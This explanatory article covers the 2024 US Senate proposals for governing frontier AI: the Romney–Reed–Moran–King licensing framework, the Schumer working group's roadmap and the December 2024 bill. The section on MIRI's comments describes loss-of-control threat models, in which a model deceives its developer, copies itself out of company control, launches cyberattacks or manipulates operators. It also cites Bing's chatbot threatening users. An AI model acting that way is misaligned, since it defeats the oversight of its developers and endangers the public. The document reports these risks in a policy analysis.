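# Licensing frontier AI in the US Senate in 2024: the Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework and the Schumer working group's roadmap

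## The two groups of senators, and the terms they used

In the spring of 2024, two groups of United States senators published plans for governing artificial intelligence (AI). On April 16, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed requiring companies to get a federal license before releasing the most advanced AI models. On May 15, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young issued a longer document that asked for at least $32 billion a year in federal money for AI innovation and proposed no license. On December 19, Romney's group introduced a bill that dropped the license and would instead have let the government forbid a release. Whether the Senate retreated from licensing, as is commonly thought, depends a good deal on who wrote each text and what counts as a license.

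### Two groups with no shared members

Schumer, a Democrat from New York, was the majority leader, the senator who controls which bills reach a vote. In 2023 he recruited Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Rounds of South Dakota and Young of Indiana, to form the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (the working group). *A Roadmap for AI*, by the policy organization Center Forward, dates the group's start to May 2023. The four senators later explained that AI did not fall under any single Senate committee and that they wanted to supplement the committees' work.

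They held three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified and open to the whole Senate. In the fall they held nine meetings called AI Insight Forums. More than 150 experts took part, from chip and software companies, universities, labor unions and civil rights groups. Over 70 senators came to at least one forum, according to *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. The ninth forum, on national security, met on December 6, as Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) noted in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*.

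Romney's group also split evenly between the parties. Romney (Utah) and Moran (Kansas) were Republicans, Reed (Rhode Island) was a Democrat, and King (Maine) was an independent who sits with the Democrats. They approached AI through national security. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee. King sat on it and co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to plan the country's cyber defenses. Their letter to the four members of the working group drew on two Senate hearings in September 2023, at which witnesses had warned that AI could help small groups develop weapons. Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024) includes the full letter.

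No senator belonged to both groups, so the absence of a license from the May roadmap was not a change of mind by the senators who had asked for one in April. In December Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined Romney's group as the fifth sponsor of its bill. In Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors described the bill as built on their earlier proposal.

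### What a letter, a roadmap and a bill can do

None of the three 2024 texts was legally binding. Romney's group sent other senators a letter with a two-page proposal attached, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), or the framework, which the policy archive AGORA has republished. The group called the letter "an attempt to start a dialogue" and asked the public for comments by May 17. That invitation appears in Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

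The working group's 31-page report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (the roadmap), had the majority leader's support but was only advice. The Senate's standing committees write its bills, and the committee with the right to handle a subject is called that subject's committee of jurisdiction. AI has several. Military uses fall to Armed Services, election rules to the Rules Committee, and much of the rest to the Commerce Committee. When the roadmap came out, Schumer told the Senate, "It's the committees that do the legislating." The working group added that its list was "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals", so what the roadmap leaves out may not be significant.

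Only a bill can become law, and most never do. After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to a committee, where it stays unless the committee takes it up. It then needs a majority in both the Senate and the House, and the president's signature. Romney's bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616, called the December bill here), went to the Commerce Committee the day he introduced it. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists nothing after that date on its page for the *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024). Unfinished bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and this Congress ended on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after the committee received the bill.

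### Models, compute and release

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers using enormous amounts of data. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models of their time. Because the term has no natural cutoff and a law needs one, each text set its own.

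The usual tool is a compute threshold, a legal line set at some number of arithmetic operations performed in training. Both the framework and the December bill set it at 10^26 operations and cover only models that are also either general-purpose or meant for sensitive areas such as biology and cyber operations. A data center capable of 10^20 operations a second would reach the threshold in about eleven and a half days at its full theoretical speed, though real training runs slower than that.

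The measure is attractive because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But it measures danger only indirectly. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford policy brief, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a company could train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, and that small models can be powerful too.

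Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its release. Testers may look for dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice real help toward a biological weapon. They may also check whether the model's safeguards make it refuse such requests, even when the user rephrases them. Testers often use red-teaming, in which they play the attacker and try to draw out harmful behavior. For dangerous abilities, the key measure is uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it. Romney's group conceded in their letter that a determined person could already find much of the worrying information online, so a model that merely repeats it adds little.

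Many companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, which lets them watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and change the model. The senators' texts use the older software term "open source" for this. Because nobody can recall the copies, a government that wants to check an open-weight model has to do so before release. A rule requiring approval before release therefore burdens developers who publish their weights the most.

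### Executive Order 14110

Romney's group took the 10^26 threshold from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report to the government. Developers of what the order called dual-use foundation models had to report any current or planned training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each contained.

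The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it could do. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards.

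The order set interim reporting thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department settled on technical conditions. Reporting was required for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. For computing clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in a single data center with fast internal connections. The framework and the December bill kept the 10^26 threshold for models but left out the lower one for biological data.

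The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model on their machines, and to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers' identities. Requirements that sellers identify and check their buyers are called know-your-customer rules, a term from banking. Both the framework and the December bill include such rules.

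The reporting rules gathered information but did not let officials stop a training run or a release. A president can act only under powers that the Constitution or Congress has granted, and Biden based the domestic reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industry and national defense.

A president can also revoke a predecessor's executive orders. Romney's group had urged Congress in April 2024 to consider "a permanent framework". On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and 77 other executive actions through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His June 2026 order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper,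 it expressly ruled out any reading of it as mandatory licensing.

### Steps of control, from disclosure to a license

Guha and colleagues sorted the AI proposals of 2023 into disclosure, registration, audits and licensing. Classifying the December bill requires a fifth category, a power to prohibit, which belongs between audits and licensing. The categories are ranked here by how much the government can stop, not by cost, so a thorough audit may well cost a developer more than a quick license.

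Disclosure is the lightest requirement. The developer must publish information about its system, and customers, journalists and courts interpret it for themselves. The essay *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, on the forum LessWrong, cites California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an example of disclosure alone.

Registration, or notice, means sending the information to a government agency, as with the reports under Executive Order 14110. A law may forbid the use of unregistered models, but the agency receives the filing without judging the product.

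In an audit, someone checks the system against a law or standard. *Auditing of AI* (2024) discusses New York City's Local Law 144, from 2021, which requires independent audits of AI systems that inform employment decisions. An audit's effect depends largely on who pays the auditor and what happens after a failure. Guha and colleagues feared that auditors hired by the companies they audit, and working to malleable standards, would approve systems without real scrutiny. An audit comes close to a license when a product must pass it before going on the market, as with the European Union's conformity assessments for high-risk AI.

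A power to prohibit lets an agency forbid an act that would otherwise be lawful. Under the December bill, a developer would test its model and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The official in charge could then review the model and prohibit its release.

Under a licensing requirement, an act is unlawful until an agency permits it. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The framework would have applied the same principle to frontier models.

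If an agency has too few staff and never responds, a developer that needs a license can't release its model, but one subject only to a power to prohibit can. A prompt, well-funded agency might make the same decisions under either rule, so the choice matters most when the agency is slow, short of money or unwilling to act.

Licenses also differ in whether they cover a company or a product. A bank needs a charter to operate but not approval for each loan, while a drug company needs approval for every new drug. In AI, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham had proposed in 2023 that a commission license dominant technology platforms, including AI developers, whereas Romney's group wanted to license the model. Licensing the company lets the government regulate everything the firm does, including work on models it never releases, and punish the firm by taking the license away. Licensing the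 model concentrates the check at release and repeats it for each new model. Someone must then decide when an updated model counts as a new one, which Guha and colleagues thought would be extremely difficult.

### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young form the working group |
| Summer 2023 | The working group holds three briefings on AI for senators |
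| September 2023 | Witnesses at two Senate hearings warn that advanced AI could help people develop weapons |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its 10^26 reporting line |
| December 6, 2023 | The ninth AI Insight Forum meets, on national security |
| April 16, 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King send the framework to the working group |
| May 15, 2024 | The working group publishes the roadmap |
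| May 17, 2024 | Public comments on the framework fall due |
| December 19, 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan introduce the December bill |

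## The April 2024 framework: a license before release

The U.S. Senate (2024) copy of the April letter is seven pages long. Romney, Reed, Moran and King spent three pages arguing that AI could help people make weapons and two on the framework, and the rest is endnotes.

Much of the plan goes back to a September 19, 2023 hearing of a homeland security subcommittee that Hassan chaired and on which Romney was the senior Republican. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Romney listed ideas then in circulation: a separate federal agency, a trial period in which experts would test each new generation of AI before its release, and tracking of powerful chips. He did not think senators could work out the technical safeguards themselves. He said that if he were running a company, he would first put someone in charge, who would then hire the experts.

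Alstott (2023), a scientist at the research organization RAND and one of the witnesses, recommended federal oversight of AI hardware, training and release in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. The framework has the same three parts in the same order, and the senators cited his testimony in their letter. Alstott also suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, several times more than any developer had yet used. Biden's order adopted the same number six weeks later.

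### Which models the framework covered

A model would need a license only if it passed the 10^26 threshold and was either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A weather-forecasting model would therefore need no license, however much computing went into it, and a small protein-design model would need none because it would fall below the threshold.

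The senators expected the rules to apply to no one at first, because they covered only models "developed in the future", which Senator Jack Reed's press release described as "still yet to be developed". In June, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) gave ChatGPT, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models, though the framework exempted every model that already existed.

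The operation count is the harder of the two conditions to dispute. Whether the framework covers a specialist model depends on what its developer intended it for, and a company could say it built a chemistry-capable model for some other purpose. The senators wrote that the operation threshold would be reevaluated regularly, but they did not say by whom or how often.

### Hardware, development and deployment

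Training at this scale takes so much computing hardware that the senators could begin with its suppliers. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of hardware for AI development would report large purchases or heavy use to the oversight entity, a federal body not yet chosen that would apply the rules. They would also have to know and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. The senators suggested the executive order's level of 10^20 operations per second as the reporting threshold but did not commit to it.

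Biden's order required owners of large computing clusters to report them. The framework would instead have required reports from companies that sold or rented out the hardware, so a company that made its own chips and kept them for its own use might have had nothing to report at the hardware stage.

Before the first training run, developers would have to notify the oversight entity that they were building a frontier model. They would have to build in safeguards against what the senators called the four extreme risks, in which AI helps someone make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They would also have to follow cybersecurity standards to prevent anyone from stealing a model or leaking it early.

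A developer could start training the day after sending the notice, and the framework gave officials no power to object. Alstott had recommended independent risk assessments before training, at regular intervals during it and again before release, with the option of holding back a model that failed. The senators kept only the check before release.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to undergo an evaluation and obtain a license from the oversight entity. The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four extreme risks. An official could not refuse a license because a model seemed biased or likely to spread false stories during an election. In their letter, the senators acknowledged both dangers and said they meant the framework to complement other proposals that dealt with them.

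Licenses would come in tiers according to how widely the developer could share the model. The senators gave examples of tiers but did not fix them. The oversight entity could license a low-risk model for open-weight release and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use. A model too dangerous to publish might therefore still be available to a hospital or a defense contractor.

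The senators wrote "would" for some duties and "could" for others, and the difference shows what they had settled on.

| Stage | Duty | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Sellers and renters report large purchases or use | Firm, but the size that triggers a report is open |
| Hardware | Sellers and renters identify and vet customers | Firm |
| Development | Developers give notice before training | Firm |
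| Development | Developers build in safeguards against the extreme risks | Firm |
| Development | Developers follow cybersecurity standards | Firm |
| Development | Developers report on their safeguards and security | Optional |
| Deployment | Developers undergo evaluation and obtain a license before release | Firm |
| Deployment | The oversight entity issues licenses in tiers | Firm, but the content of the tiers is open |
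| All stages | The oversight entity studies new risks and reports to Congress | Firm |

The framework would have required a license before release but left Congress to decide whether to require a progress report on safeguards. Without that report, officials would have known that a company was training a frontier model but might have learned nothing about its safeguards until the company applied to release it. By then the company would already have spent the money on training, and officials would have been under the most pressure to approve.

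### A license for the release, not the company

The framework would require a license to release a frontier model, not to train one or to operate as an AI developer. A company without a license could lawfully train a frontier model, provided that it gave notice and met the safeguard and security duties. The evaluation would cover the model's safeguards, and the license tiers would determine how widely the model could be released. People often mistake the framework for a plan to license developers, and its wording encourages this because developers would "undergo evaluation and obtain a license".

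Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed something closer to a company license in 2023. Under their plan, according to Roll Call, companies developing advanced models would have to register with a federal agency, which could audit the models and issue licenses. At the September hearing another witness, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested licensing users once they had learned when to trust a given AI system, much as states license drivers.

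The choice matters most for a company that behaves badly. Under the framework, a developer that had hidden test results for one model would face the same evaluation for its next one as a developer with a clean record. The senators did not include a power to bar a company from the field, or even to withdraw a license after granting it, though withdrawal would achieve little once a model's weights are public.

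### Three models on one cluster

A cluster at the executive order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second would need 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, at full speed to reach the framework's threshold. Real training is slower because much of a cluster's capacity is lost to moving data between chips and recovering from faults. At a third of full speed, the same run would take about 35 days.

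A developer rents the cluster to train a general-purpose chatbot with 3 × 10^26 operations, which takes about 104 days at a third of full speed. The cloud company checks who the developer is and reports the rental. The developer notifies the oversight entity before training starts, trains the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and secures the weights. When training ends, the developer wants to offer the chatbot to the public and publish the weights. The oversight entity evaluates the safeguards and might allow the chatbot but refuse the open-weight release. The developer can do neither until the entity decides, but it can let its own engineers use the model from the first day.

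A second developer trains a biology model on DNA and protein sequences with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or about 42 days of cluster time. The model cannot hold a conversation, but its developer intends it for bioengineering, so the framework covers it and imposes the same duties as for the chatbot. The evaluation would be harder, because the skill of designing useful proteins may be hard to separate from the skill of designing harmful ones, and a safeguard that blocks harmful designs could also impair useful ones. The tier of vetted customers makes sense for this sort of model, and the developer might supply only drug companies and university laboratories.

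A third developer stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations, after about 31 days. Its model is general-purpose and may be nearly as capable as models just over the threshold. The cloud company would still have to report the rental, because that duty depends on the amount of hardware rented, not on the finished model. But the developer would not have to give notice, adopt safeguards or undergo an evaluation, and it could publish the weights as soon as training ends.

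The framework would also not have covered a smaller biology model trained with 10^24 operations, mostly on biological sequences. That is ten times the executive order's special reporting threshold for such models, but only a hundredth of the framework's threshold.

Companies do build leading models below the threshold. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the remark in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) and added that Anthropic had since June recommended a regulatory line of 10^25. A developer using the cluster above at a third of full speed would cross that line in three and a half days. The framework allowed for a lower threshold later, but someone would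 have had to lower it in time to cover such models.

### Four candidates for the oversight entity

Romney had wanted to start by putting someone in charge, but the senators left it to Congress to decide who. They listed four candidates and briefly made the case for each.

The first was a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for security risks. Its appeal was that it could coordinate specialists while they stayed in their own departments.

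The senators' only argument for the Department of Commerce was that it contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Biden's order had already told NIST to write guidance on evaluating AI for cyber and biological harms, and had required developers to send their reports to Commerce.

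The framework listed the most detailed qualifications for the Department of Energy. The department has expertise in high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories, and has long handled classified information and restricted data. The last option was a new agency, on the reasoning that frontier models pose novel risks that do not fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

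The senators wanted whichever body Congress chose to be staffed by skilled AI scientists and engineers and by experts in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, whom other agencies could lend. Hiring the scientists and engineers would have been difficult. Gregory Allen, who had helped run AI policy at the Defense Department, testified at the September hearing that the government had a dramatic shortage of AI talent.

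In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, Nicholas Reese of New York University's Center for Global Affairs objected to two of the senators' candidates for the oversight role. He said that Commerce and NIST were not set up as oversight agencies and that Congress would have to change their authority by statute. He called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence services. He preferred an office in the Department of Homeland Security that already worked on weapons of mass destruction but was not on the senators' list.

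The point about statutes is true but a weak objection, since all four options needed an act of Congress. NIST's lack of enforcement experience is more serious, because a licensing body has to be able to refuse licenses to powerful companies and defend those refusals.

### What the senators left out

On the day of the announcement, the Utah news outlet KSL remarked in *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* that the letter had few specifics. Some of the gaps are normal in an outline, but how others were filled would have determined how strict the system was.

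The framework made it unlawful to release a model without a license, but set no fine, prison term or other penalty for doing so or for failing to give notice before training.

The framework also set no deadlines for the oversight entity, so a developer with a safe model could wait indefinitely if the regulator was overworked. A law that required an answer within 90 days, or treated silence as approval after that, would have burdened developers much less than one with no limit, and the framework allowed either.

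The senators also did not provide for appeals, so a developer that thought officials had misjudged its safeguards could have relied only on general law. It is unclear who would do the testing. Developers would "undergo" evaluation, which could mean testing by government scientists, by an outside auditor, or by the developer itself, which would then hand over the results. The senators' December bill answered most of these questions, with penalties, deadlines and an appeals process.

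The remaining gap was models that a company uses but never releases. The company would still have to meet the development-stage duties to give notice, build in safeguards and protect the weights. But no one would evaluate the model, and the company could use it indefinitely for its own software, research or security. This limit is reasonable for a plan aimed at terrorists and hostile states, since outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach unless they steal it, but it is less reasonable if the model itself might cause harm without anyone misusing it.

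### MIRI's objection: loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made that argument on May 17, 2024, the last day for comments. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but said that it dealt only with people misusing AI and left out the possibility that a very capable system would act in harmful ways that neither its developer nor its user intended. Researchers call the worst version "loss of control." Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, had already warned one of Schumer's AI Insight Forums that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current understanding would lead to loss of control.

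MIRI admitted in 2024 that it had little evidence of actual harm. Its example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users in 2023 although Microsoft plainly had not wanted it to. The harm was minor, but MIRI argued that developers could not predict such behavior and that the same unpredictability would do more harm in systems able to act on their own. It added that OpenAI and Anthropic already listed these dangers in their safety policies, including a model that launches a cyberattack to gain resources, copies itself out of the company's control, or manipulates its operators.

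If that is right, a check before release comes too late, because a model could deceive its developer or copy itself elsewhere during training or internal testing. MIRI therefore asked for evaluations during development as well as before deployment, and for security standards designed to prevent a model from escaping as well as being stolen.

Nobody knew how to run the tests well. To check for misuse, evaluators can ask experts which actions would be most dangerous and see whether a novice with the model can perform them. To check for loss of control, they would need to know everything the model can do, including things nobody thought to ask of it. MIRI acknowledged that this would probably take significant new research. Congress could have required developers to run the best available tests and report the results without making the license depend on them. That would have answered the fair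 objection that a license should not depend on a test that does not exist yet.

In its other comments, MIRI accepted the framework's focus on misuse but identified weak points in it, one of which concerned open-weight release. Developers commonly use fine-tuning, or further training, to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can easily undo that with more fine-tuning. MIRI said that evaluators should treat a model bound for open release as though it had no such safeguards. This undercuts the framework's test, which considered whether a model had sufficient safeguards.

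MIRI also wanted the law to require outside audits, so that companies would not be "grading their own homework". It warned that the compute threshold would become outdated quickly because developers were learning to reach the same capability with less computing, and it estimated that the amount needed halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in April 2024 would need about 6 × 10^24 in December 2026, a little below the threshold Anthropic now recommends.

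Romney's group did not take up the objection about loss of control. Their December bill barred the new office from requiring developers to test for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It also defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so purely internal use still needed no evaluation. Senator Maggie Hassan's press release presented the bill as a defense against misuse. For other dangers, the bill kept only the framework's duty to study unforeseen risks and report on them to Congress.

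This seems unlikely to have been an oversight. Biden's order, which the senators used as their model for the threshold, listed evasion of human control among the dangers of advanced AI. The Federal Register text also called for developers' test results on whether a model could replicate itself. Hassan had raised AI systems that "might behave in unintended ways" at the September 2023 hearing. Romney told Roll Call in June 2024, a few weeks after MIRI's letter, that he wanted restrictions on actions that could have "existential" consequences.

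Supporters also used the word "existential" for the bill. In ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it the first comprehensive legislation to address existential risks from AI. That description is defensible, since a pandemic engineered with AI's help could be an existential risk, but it could mislead readers because the bill does not cover loss of control. A 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal did direct federal evaluators to test for loss of control, which MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* noted with approval.

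## The May 2024 roadmap: funding, and requests to committees

In their May 2024 roadmap, Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young asked Congress for a great deal of money and gave its committees a long list of laws and questions to consider. They asked the committees to work out when the law should require a company to test a model before release, and when a model might be dangerous enough to classify as a state secret. They did not propose a regulator or a compute threshold.

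### Closed forums and a rule of consensus

The nine AI Insight Forums ran from September 13 to December 6, 2023. Senators moderated while the experts debated one another. The working group invited all senators and Senate staff, but not the public. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, described the process as months of closed-door meetings. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) noted that some senators, including Elizabeth Warren, questioned whether the forums were open enough. The working group did publish the participants' names and links to their written statements.

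The eighth forum covered catastrophic risk. Its 17 participants included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, as well as the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng and the venture capitalist Martin Casado, both public critics of fears about catastrophic AI risk. According to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's summary, the participants' level of concern "varied substantially", and they mostly agreed only that managing the risks would take more research and collaboration.

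At the second forum, on innovation, all 21 participants agreed that the government should spend at least as much on AI research as a national commission had recommended in 2021, which was $32 billion a year from fiscal year 2026.

The senators limited the roadmap to "areas of consensus", which favors spending. Few people invited to discuss innovation will object to research money, but almost any binding control on AI companies will have an opponent among them. The absence of a licensing proposal therefore suggests that the four senators had found no agreement on one, but it is little evidence of what each of them thought of the idea.

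Romney's group had used the same forums. The U.S. Senate copy of its April letter includes, as evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons, a statement submitted to the eighth forum by Rocco Casagrande of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific.

### At least $32 billion a year

The roadmap's largest request was for "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation". The working group wanted the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes the annual spending bills, to reach that level "as soon as possible". It set no date and did not divide the sum among programs.

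The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and which Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired. The commissioners were thinking mainly of China. NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and recommended doubling civilian spending on AI research and development every year until it reached $32 billion. *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) described the 750-page report as going far beyond a law Congress had enacted two months earlier, which aimed at little more than $1 billion a year across three civilian agencies.

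The $32 billion figure is a growth target, not a sum of project costs. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) started from the roughly $1 billion that federal agencies had spent in fiscal year 2020. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* then doubled the amount each year, from $2 billion for fiscal year 2022 to $32 billion for 2026, for a five-year total of $62 billion. The commissioners called all their figures "initial estimates" and settled on them more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, so they were not calculating what it would cost to govern frontier models.

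By the time of the roadmap, the government was far behind this schedule. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, put AI research spending at $3.12 billion in fiscal year 2023 and $2.98 billion in 2024. The commission had wanted $8 billion for 2024. Reaching $32 billion a year would have meant raising spending by about $29 billion, to almost eleven times the 2024 level.

The ordinary budget could not cover that. Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge*, explained that Congress had capped spending for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Congress can exempt money from such caps by designating it as emergency spending, so the working group asked the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency legislation to cover the shortfall. Schumer had helped arrange similar funding for the semiconductor industry in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

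Public accounts of the request differed. Schumer told the Senate that the group recommended "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding", which sounds like a single payment. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, reported that the sum covered three years. The roadmap gives it as an annual figure, and three years at the full rate would have cost $96 billion.

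Defense money would have been additional. Schumer said at a press conference that it would be "probably about as large as the non-defense", according to Ambrose. The commission had recommended about a quarter of that, $8 billion a year, for military AI research, though Schumer's figure may have covered more than research.

The working group also broadened the purpose of the money. The commission had proposed $32 billion for research and development, but the working group proposed it for "AI innovation", with priorities that included grants to local election offices, new computer systems for federal agencies and overdue maintenance at NIST. Spread across all of these, the same sum would have bought less research than the commission intended.

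### The money for safety work

The working group listed twelve civilian priorities for the emergency money. The most directly relevant to dangerous models was NIST's AI work, including testing facilities and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST to develop ways of evaluating advanced AI. The list also included research on making AI systems more transparent and secure, and money for the Bureau of Industry and Security to hire staff and buy the software it needed to enforce export controls.

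A separate list of twelve defense priorities began with three on weapons risks:

- testing facilities and model evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons
- work by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse
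- further progress in using AI to synthesize chemicals and biological materials, together with safeguards against dangerous ones

Most of the other nine concerned the military's own use of AI, in logistics, weapons platforms and command systems.

The senators gave no dollar amounts for these items, so the share of the $32 billion that would have gone to safety can't be calculated. The tests they wanted to fund are the kind that the framework's oversight entity would have needed, and Congress could have adopted both proposals without contradiction. Romney's group wanted a regulator staffed with skilled scientists but requested no money to pay them, while Schumer's group wanted to fund scientists and their equipment without giving them any say over releases.

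### What the working group asked of companies

The chapter "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" takes up about a page and a half of the roadmap's 31 pages. In it, the working group first encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards".

This is the closest the roadmap comes to a check before release. It is broader than the framework's license in that it applies to any AI system and any kind of harm. But the company would judge for itself whether it had met the standard, and nothing would happen if it released a system that fell short.

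It is also unclear which standards the senators meant. To comply, a company would need to know, for example, how much help a model may give a novice with a biological weapon before it fails a test. The experts at the eighth forum had agreed that the field still needed "standard baselines for risk assessment", so the senators asked the committees to support developing and standardizing the tests. Until someone had done that work, the request to companies could do little about the worst risks.

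### Capabilities or computing power

The working group then considered which models a law should cover. Experts at the forums had proposed several criteria, including technical specifications such as training compute or the number of parameters. Another option was to go by how the AI is used, as the European Union largely does. Its AI Act sets tighter rules for AI in areas such as medicine, critical infrastructure and policing, as Jalonick explained.

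The senators preferred rules based on capabilities, meaning what a system can do. They asked the committees to consider rules of this kind that would also protect companies' proprietary information, leave room for innovation and change as research advanced. Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed this approach for biological risks. She told Frazier it would be important for continued innovation in AI and biotechnology.

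The case for a rule based on capabilities is clearest for the small biology models that fall below the framework's threshold. Such a rule would cover one of these models as soon as tests showed that it was good at designing dangerous proteins. It could also exempt a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations if the model couldn't provide useful information about weapons. The framework would require a license for that model regardless.

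The framework's first duties would have applied before training, when there is no model to test. Under a law that depended only on measured capabilities, a developer could not know at that stage whether it was covered. Testing after training can also fall short, because evaluators may miss an ability that a determined user later finds.

The working group evidently recognized that tests could not always measure capabilities directly, and it encouraged committees to explore "proxy metrics that may be used in the interim". Training compute is the best-known such metric, so the roadmap left room for a 10^26 threshold as a stopgap. The two groups of senators differed mainly over which measure should come first, compute or capabilities.

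### When to require evaluation before release

The request closest to the Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework is one sentence, in which the working group encouraged the committees to develop an analytical framework specifying "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation of AI models".

The senators asked only which circumstances would warrant requiring evaluation before release, which implies that some would. Elsewhere they were careful to leave open whether a measure was needed. They asked committees to determine "when, or if" export controls should apply to powerful AI systems, and to explore "whether there is a need" for a center where AI companies and the government could share information about risks. This may be reading a lot into wording that four offices had to agree on, but a committee that wanted to require tests could fairly have cited the sentence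 in support.

A required evaluation is not itself a license. The roadmap's wording would fit a duty only to run tests, a power to prohibit, or a license, and the senators expressed no preference among them.

The working group was just as noncommittal about open-weight release, where the framework would have let officials refuse permission. It asked committees to investigate the policy implications of different ways of releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open.

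The working group also wanted committees to support red-teaming, commercial auditing standards, physical and cyber security standards, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. Only one of the six requests in the chapter's list was for legislation, specifically bills to advance research on AI risks and ways to manage them.

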